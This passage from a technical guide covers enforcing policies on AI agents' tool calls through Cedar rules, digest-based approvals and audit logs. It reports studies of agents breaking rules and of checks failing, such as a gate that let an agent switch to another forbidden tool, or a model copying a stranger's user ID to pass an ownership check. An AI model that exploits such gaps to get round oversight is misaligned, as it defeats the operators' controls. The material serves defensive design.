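### Two proposals to the IETF

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 address these mismatches. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it.

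Pelov (2026), in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, describes four gaps in the November 2025 version of MCP:

- Nothing marks a tool as fully described by its schemas.
- Nobody except the server vouches that the tool behaves as declared.
- Definitions have no version number or digest (a short code calculated from the content), so a client can't show that the definition it approved is still in force.
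- Errors are free text, with no standard way to say whether a retry is safe or the action has already happened.

The last gap affects R7, because the shop could use a machine-readable error to decide whether to release a reservation after a timeout. Pelov asks whether the IETF should define a class of "bounded" tools with complete schemas for inputs, results and errors, but deliberately proposes no mechanism.

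The shop wrote `issue_refund` itself, so ordinary software can check calls to it even without such a class. Pelov therefore overstates one consequence of lacking the class, which is that any authorization decision would need a language model to interpret the call. The argument is stronger for tools written by strangers.

Das (2026), in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, proposes a specific check between the model's output and the tool. The host would:

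1. parse the arguments and write them in a standard form, so that equivalent JSON always gives the same text;
2. calculate a digest of that text;
3. hold the call while it checks the policy, and issue a single-use approval for that digest;
4. just before the tool runs, confirm that the digest still matches and mark the approval as used.

Each call in a group needs its own approval, and a timeout must never let a call through. For MCP, Das places the check in the client, where it covers every server the agent can reach. If the host might be compromised, a separate program should hold the tool credentials.

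The draft's sample Python code does not fully implement this idea. It calculates both digests from the same tool call, moments apart, and looks up the approval only by an ID. If something changed the amount after approval, both digests would include the new amount and the check would pass. A developer should store the digest with the approval and compare the final call with that. Even then, a matching digest proves only that the call is unchanged, so the check cannot catch a mistaken approval.

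Both documents are individual drafts, not IETF standards. Pelov's expires on January 4, 2027, and Das's on February 28, 2027. Das's draft relies on a companion draft for its central data format and reports no tests. It also mentions an international patent application on related ideas, which companies would want to examine before adopting the draft.

### Signs of a missing or broken check

The shop can find many of these faults by comparing its payment records with its authorization log:

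| Sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| A refund has no matching decision | The refund took another route, or the software failed to log the decision |
| A refund differs from the call in its decision record | Something changed the call, or the check and the tool parsed it differently |
| A known forbidden call leaves no denial in the log | The check is not running, or it does not log refusals |
| Refunds continue while the policy engine is down | The check allows calls when it fails |

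This comparison needs complete records. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark for MCP-style systems, requires each record to identify the requester, operation, resource, decision and reason. It scores the logs separately from the protection because a system can block an attack without recording a denial, for example by returning an empty result. LlamaIndex similarly treats a call to a nonexistent tool as an ordinary error for the model, so a probe for hidden tools may not appear as a security event.

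Logs can also be wrong if separate code writes them. In Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, the same branch of the program creates each decision and its record from the same values, and the signed token includes the record's number. The shop could store that number with each payment. Without such a link, the operator may be unable to tell which decision caused a loss. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) call this threat repudiation in *Agentao*.

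*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a gate that blocked an agent's first forbidden change but then switched off for the rest of the turn. In 13 test cases, researchers made the agent try a different forbidden tool next, and the gate allowed it every time. The gate also allowed retries after the program meant to correct the agent had crashed.

A test with one bad call and one refusal would miss this fault. The shop should send several forbidden refunds in a row, try them through every other route it knows of, and repeat the test with the policy engine switched off. No money should move in any of these tests, and every refusal by a working check should appear in the log.

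## Translating a written policy and measuring what is enforced

A check can run on every path to a tool and still enforce the wrong rule. Each check began as an English sentence that someone had to translate into code. A language model can draft the code, and other software can then search the draft for mistakes.

### From English to Cedar

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a translator of this kind. AWS describes it as a loop:

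1. An administrator explains in English which tools the agent may call and under what conditions.
2. A language model writes the explanation as Cedar policies.
3. Cedar's validator checks the names and types in the policies.
4. Cedar Analysis, which uses the solver method described earlier, looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.
5. Any errors guide the next draft.

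AWS says the loop makes the policies significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

Suppose the administrator writes that refunds may go out by bank transfer or by card, and the model drafts this:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  context.method == "bank_transfer" &&
  context.method == "card_refund"
};
```

The validator accepts the draft because the field exists and both comparisons have the right types. Cedar Analysis finds that the rule can never allow a refund, since one field cannot hold two values at once. The model should have written `||` (or) instead of `&&` (and). AWS's example has the same mistake, requiring a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers.

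The reverse mistake produces a rule that always applies. The administrator wants to allow refunds up to $200, and larger ones only with an approval that the shop has on record:

```cedar
when {
  context.amount <= 20000 ||
  (context.amount > 20000 || context.approved)
}
```

Every amount is either at most $200 or above $200, so this condition is always true and the approval makes no difference. The second `||` should be `&&`.

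Two rules can also be sensible separately and conflict when combined. R12 is an exception to R6, the 30-day limit, and a model that translates them one at a time might write:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource is Order)
when { context.now > resource.refund_deadline };

permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource is Order)
when {
  context.now > resource.refund_deadline &&
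  resource.shop_at_fault
};
```

The `forbid` overrides the `permit`, so the shop refuses all late refunds. AgentCore analyzes the whole set of policies when an administrator attaches it to a gateway, and if it finds a conflict like this, the attachment fails with an explanation. The shop can fix this by moving the exception into the `forbid` as `unless { resource.shop_at_fault }`.

### An edit that permits more

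Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. Here the shop permits refunds up to $500 except by bank transfer, and a developer adds a condition to the exception:

```diff
 permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
 when { context.amount <= 50000 }
 unless {
-  context.method == "bank_transfer"
+  context.method == "bank_transfer" && context.amount > 20000
 };
```

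The extra condition loosens the policy because it narrows the exception. The new policy allows a $150 bank transfer that the old one refused. The comparison labels refunds "more permissive" and any unaffected action "equivalent". In AWS's example, a similar edit allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the previous version would have blocked.

AWS says such reports contain no false positives, but a person still has to decide whether each result is a fault. For example, the shop may have wanted to allow small bank transfers, and a rule that always applies may be right for a tool that only shows opening hours.

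### Consistent rules that miss the intent

A model might translate R3, the $500 limit on the refund and store credit together, like this:

```cedar
context.amount <= 50000 && context.store_credit <= 50000
```

The names and types are correct, and the condition allows some requests and refuses others, so Cedar Analysis reports no errors. Yet a customer can still receive $400 and $300, because the rule doesn't match the English sentence. Cedar Analysis can't detect the mismatch because it checks only the rule.

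Such a mistake can begin earlier, in the schema. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band download a new album. If the schema gives each user a role, the rule becomes `principal.role == "band member"`, and members of any band can download it. If the schema connects each album to a band and each band to its members, the rule can limit downloads to her band. Later checks don't detect the error in the first version because they all use that schema's vocabulary. The shop would make the same mistake with R5 if it wrote "the customer" as a role instead of comparing the customer with the order's owner.

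AutoCedar tries to settle the meaning before anyone writes the policy. A model splits the English text into small conditions, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves each one beside its source sentence. When the text does not say whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks. Ordinary software then combines the approved conditions into floors, which describe requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. For one kind of user, action and resource, let *L* be the requests in any floor, *U* the requests that every ceiling allows, and *P* the requests that the finished policy allows. The policy passes if

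*L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*.

A model writes the policy *P* and a solver tests it. If *P* goes beyond the ceiling *U*, the model receives an example of a request that should fail and an instruction to tighten the policy. If *P* leaves out part of the floor *L*, the model receives an instruction to loosen it. The model cannot change the floors or ceilings to make its policy pass.

Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 requirements for which they already had a correct policy. With the same model, AutoCedar produced an exactly equivalent policy in 178 cases and direct translation in 132. AutoCedar returned a policy in 197 cases, so 19 policies passed every check and still differed from the correct one. A shop's error rate would probably be higher. The researchers began with complete formal specifications and had a model rewrite them in English, whereas a shop's written policy often leaves out cases its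 staff have never had to discuss.

A second benchmark supplied the floors and ceilings in advance. AutoCedar met them in all 221 tasks, even with a small model, and took fewer than three attempts on average. Writing the Cedar code therefore seems easier than deciding what it must enforce.

Of 316 access requests based on requirements for course registration, conference management and hospital records, AutoCedar's schemas could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct translation could express 253 and decided only 109 correctly. Most of its errors came from the hospital records, where its schema defined actions and resources too broadly to preserve distinctions the rules depended on.

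For a rate limit like R7, AutoCedar confirms only that the rule names a counter and a threshold. The counter's accuracy depends on software outside the policy.

### Few benchmarks state a policy

A translator needs a written policy, and researchers who test agents rarely provide one. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, the study behind the earlier airline examples, reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and recorded what each one tells the agent:

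| Policy given to the agent | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| General goals only | 19 |
| Concrete rules | 5 |
| Rules for one particular task | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 |

The first two rows make up 85% of the total. One benchmark requires an agent to refuse to help forge a passport but includes no rule that safety comes before the user's request. Others include goals such as discretion, which no program can check.

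Unwritten rules can also be inconsistent. In one task from a benchmark for sales agents, the agent must refuse to say whether a potential customer counts as qualified, in order to protect privacy. In another, it must answer almost the same question. Hong and colleagues concluded that no single concrete rule fits both tasks.

All five benchmarks with concrete rules concern agents with a narrow job, four of them in customer service. The refund shop is therefore the kind of case where formal rules are most practical. With only five such benchmarks, any estimate of how much of a policy can be enforced by software is based on very few policies.

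### What a program could enforce

Hong and colleagues studied two of those five policies, one for an airline agent in τ²-bench and one for an in-car voice assistant. For a third field, they had language models write 88 rules for an assistant that works with medical records. They excluded sentences that only gave information or did not concern the agent's behavior, then judged whether a program could enforce each of the remaining 126 requirements.

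| Policy | Requirements | A program could enforce | Needing only API validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 (82%) | 34 |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) | 11 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) | 16 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 |

API validation is a check that the tool's own code runs before the tool acts, such as comparing a ticket's owner with the user. Only five of the 93 requirements, all medical, needed temporal logic (for rules about the order of events) or information-flow tracking (for rules about the movement of data). Much research on agents concentrates on those two methods, but an ordinary `if` statement would have covered most of these policies.

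Schema constraints cover at most 29% of the 93 enforceable requirements, and probably much less. Excluding the requirements covered by API validation and the five harder ones leaves 27, and those 27 also include user confirmations, fixed reply texts and combinations of methods.

JSON Schema could enforce more than that, because API validation covers two kinds of check. Ownership checks look up records, which no schema can do. Others test only for a fixed value. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) copies checks of this second kind from the medical server into Cedar, including one that requires a medication order to have the status "active". A schema could enforce that with `const`, and the model would then have the rule before it writes the call.

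The 33 requirements that no program could enforce fall into four groups:

- Style, such as keeping a neutral tone.
- A ban on invented information.
- Procedures within the conversation, such as asking for the user's details before the details of the trip.
- Common sense, as in the earlier rule on compensation.

Some of these can become enforceable if the developer changes the design. For example, one agent could collect the user's details and pass them to a second agent that handles the trip.

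### Violations and completed tasks

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without checks for the enforceable rules. The prompt contained the whole policy in every run.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
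| Medical, general web requests | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| Medical, eight specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, violations rose to 78% with general web requests and to 62% with specific tools. The airline and car results came from ordinary benchmark tasks, though some airline customers asked for things the policy forbids.

The two medical rows isolate the effect of a narrower interface. In the first, the agent wrote its own web requests, and in the second, it had a separate tool for each operation. Neither setup checked policy. The share of runs that broke a rule fell from 39% to 23%.

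With the checks on, violations fell to zero because the tools blocked every call that broke an implemented rule. Task completion rose in every comparison. The increase was statistically significant for the car assistant and for the medical agent with specific tools, but not for the airline agent, whose 50 tasks were too few to rule out a small loss. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message helps because an agent that would have finished with a forbidden action can try a permitted one instead.

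The violation rates are approximate. Some checks needed an argument the original tool did not have, so the researchers paused the run and asked the model to supply it. If the model could not, they counted a violation, although missing information does not prove the action was forbidden. They could not classify another 10% of GPT-5's airline runs.

### A user number from the model

Those extra arguments weaken some of the checks. The original `cancel_ticket` takes only a ticket number. The version with checks also takes a `user_id` and cancels the ticket only if that ID matches the ticket's owner.

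If the model fills in both arguments, it can look up a stranger's ticket, read the owner's number in the result and copy it into the call. The check then passes, just as R4 would pass if the model supplied a false `order_total`. The check therefore does not show who is making the request, though it still catches an agent that has the right user number and confuses two tickets.

The checks added arguments to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools. The added arguments may not all be identities, but it matters who supplies each one. "Zero violations" means that no call failed the test in the code, which may be weaker than the written rule on ownership. The shop can take the number from the login instead, as described earlier.

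### The same medical policy in Cedar

Hong and colleagues added checks for 23 of the 34 medical requirements that a program could enforce. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage unit for each drug. Mondl and colleagues tried to cover more of the same policy by having a model write the rules.

Gemini 3 Pro drafted Cedar policies from the written rules, the agent's prompt and the tool descriptions. Cedar's own tools checked the syntax, the schema and the logic, and returned errors to Gemini up to three times. A second model then judged whether the policies matched the English text. The final rules are only partly a translation from English, because Claude Opus 4.7 separately added checks that were missing from the written policy, copying them from the existing medical server.

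The researchers did not run a new agent. They replayed recorded runs from the earlier study and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. These are the runs that had already passed the hand-written checks:

| Tasks | Runs that tried to write data | Blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86 | 85 |
| Attempts at manipulation | 32 | 32 |

### Coverage or overblocking

Mondl and colleagues take these results as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. They may be right, because the policy requires user confirmation before every write, so an agent that skipped this step violated the policy even if the task was harmless.

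The figures are equally consistent with the Cedar policies being too strict. The policies stopped nearly every run that tried to change a record, even though none of the ordinary tasks requires the agent to break a rule. A single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 86 out of 86 and 32 out of 32, so a block rate alone cannot distinguish a thorough policy from one that makes the agent useless.

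The answer depends on whether users had confirmed the blocked writes. The medical server has a tool that shows the patient's details and asks the user to reply "CONFIRM". If the agents had used it properly, many of the blocks were mistakes; otherwise, the blocks were correct. Someone would have to review a sample of the blocked writes to find out, and the study reports no such review. A replay also cannot show whether a live agent would have asked for confirmation after the refusal and then completed the task.

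The rules also blocked 82 of the 214 ordinary runs that only read data. One rule that can block such runs forbids requests for more than 50 records at a time. The written policy says only to retrieve what is needed, and the translation added the limit of 50. Another such rule forbids any tool call after an error, so the agent cannot correct a bad argument and try again.

The published rules contain several examples of valid code that differs from its English description:

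- One rule should stop the agent from reading clinical data without naming a patient. It blocks a call that contains `"patient_id":null`, but a call that leaves the field out does not match that text and would pass this rule.
- An early draft banned urgent orders completely, although the policy allows them if the user asks for urgency. A later version corrected this.
- One of the copied rules requires every stated priority to be "stat", the medical term for immediately. Another rule forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. An ordinary order therefore cannot state any priority.

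The last two rules are logically consistent, since an urgent order satisfies both and an order with no priority also passes. An analyzer that looks for impossible rules would therefore not reject them. A single test case, an order for a routine blood test marked "routine", would expose the problem.

### Why earlier events mattered so often

Only 5 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, yet many of the rules that blocked the most calls in the replay depend on earlier events:

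| Rule | Calls blocked | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity before a write | 416 | Conversation |
| Get confirmation before a write | 416 | Conversation |
| Stop after a tool error | 346 | Previous result |
| Stated priority must be "stat" | 280 | One argument |
| Look up the patient before a write | 175 | Earlier calls |
| No backdating unless the user asked for it | 174 | Conversation and clock |
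| No repeat of a failed write | 173 | Earlier calls |

Rules about earlier events account for about 60% of all blocks, even without the backdating rule. The first two rules test the same recorded fact, so they always block the same calls. The share is still above half when those shared blocks are counted only once.

The two findings are compatible because Hong and colleagues counted requirements, whereas the table shows the number of refusals. A single confirmation rule can cause many refusals because it applies to every write. Hong and colleagues also put user confirmation in its own category, although a confirmation is an earlier event too.

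Some rules also changed type in translation. The medical server checks that a patient exists by querying its database. The replay had no database, so Mondl and colleagues instead required the agent to have looked up the patient earlier in the run, which is a rule about history. Designers can often do the reverse and replace a rule about history with a check of stored data, as the shop does when it saves the result of an identity check in the session record. Hong and colleagues' finding therefore shows that developers can usually avoid special languages for temporal rules, but an agent's earlier actions may still matter often.

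Separate software interprets the earlier events in the conversation and passes Cedar simple facts such as `user_confirmed_write`. To detect urgency, it searches the user's messages for words such as "rush" and "hurry", so a user who wrote "no rush" might appear to have asked for an urgent order. Cedar Analysis cannot find such an error because it happens before Cedar receives the request.

### Whose fault a late refund was

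A program can check R12, the exception for late refunds that are the shop's fault, if the shop replaces the question of fault with one the program can answer. Hong and colleagues treat the choice between a stricter and a looser wording as an engineering decision based on effort and remaining risk.

A stricter version allows a late refund only if the warehouse has recorded that it sent the wrong item. A looser version allows one if the customer has filed a fault report through the shop's website. Here is how the two versions would treat four late claims:

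| Claim | Shop at fault? | Stricter version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse recorded that it sent the wrong lamp | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| A kettle with a manufacturing defect failed on day 40, and the customer reported it | Yes | Refuse | Allow |
| The customer dropped the lamp and reported it as faulty | No | Refuse | Allow |
| The customer no longer wants the lamp and filed no report | No | Refuse | Refuse |

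The stricter version denies payment to the customer with the defective kettle, while the looser one pays the customer who dropped the lamp. More people would probably file false reports under the looser version once they learned that a report was enough to get paid.

The shop can use both versions together, much as AutoCedar uses floors and ceilings. Let *S* be the claims that the stricter version allows, *F* the claims in which the shop is really at fault, and *L* the claims that the looser version allows. If the shop has chosen well, then

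*S* ⊆ *F* ⊆ *L*.

Software can pay every claim in *S*, refuse every claim outside *L* and send the rest to a clerk. Imagine that clerks have already decided 200 late claims and found the shop at fault in 80. The stricter version would have allowed 30 claims, all of them fair, and the looser version 130, including all 80 fair ones:

| Method | Fair claims refused | Unfair claims paid | Claims a clerk must decide |
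|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter version alone | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Looser version alone | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Both, with a clerk for the rest | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The zeros in the last row depend on the clerk deciding every case correctly. The method halves the clerk's work, but R12 still requires judgement. A language model could summarize the evidence for the clerk, but if the model made the decision, a persuasive customer could influence the result.

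With the clerk's decision on record, the combined rule is:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource is Order)
when { context.now > resource.refund_deadline }
unless {
  resource.sent_wrong_item ||
  (resource.fault_report_filed && resource.clerk_found_fault)
};
```

The warehouse, the website and the clerk's own tool write the three facts, and the agent never does. Each fact should start as false, because Cedar would skip the prohibition if any of them were missing.

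### A checklist for the finished policy

The shop needs to measure both the share of forbidden calls the software blocks and the share of legitimate calls it allows, because software can score perfectly on either measure alone by refusing or allowing every call.

1. **Rules enforced.** List every sentence of the written policy with the check that enforces it, the facts that the check uses and the source of each fact. An ownership check that takes the user's number from the model does not count as enforcing R5. Where a check covers only part of a rule, write down the part it misses.
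2. **Forbidden calls allowed.** For each rule, try calls that break only that rule, so that another check cannot hide a fault. For R12, send a late claim on an order with no fault recorded.
3. **Legitimate calls refused.** Collect real requests that staff would approve, and add cases at the limits, such as a refund of exactly $500 or one on day 30. If the shop tests *n* randomly chosen legitimate calls and the software refuses none, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at the 95% confidence level. With 300 calls this falls to 1%, compared with 26% for the 10 calls in the ScopeGate test.
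4. **Tasks completed.** Run a live agent with the checks on and off, because a replay cannot show whether the agent recovers from a refusal. Count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.
5. **Rules left to judgement.** Name the person who decides each one and count the cases that reach them. Have two people decide some of the same cases separately. If they often disagree about whose fault a late refund was, the written rule needs more detail before anyone translates it.
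6. **Changes.** After every edit, compare the old and new policies with an analyzer where the language allows it, and have someone approve each new permission. Then repeat the tests, since the comparison does not cover the software that supplies the facts.
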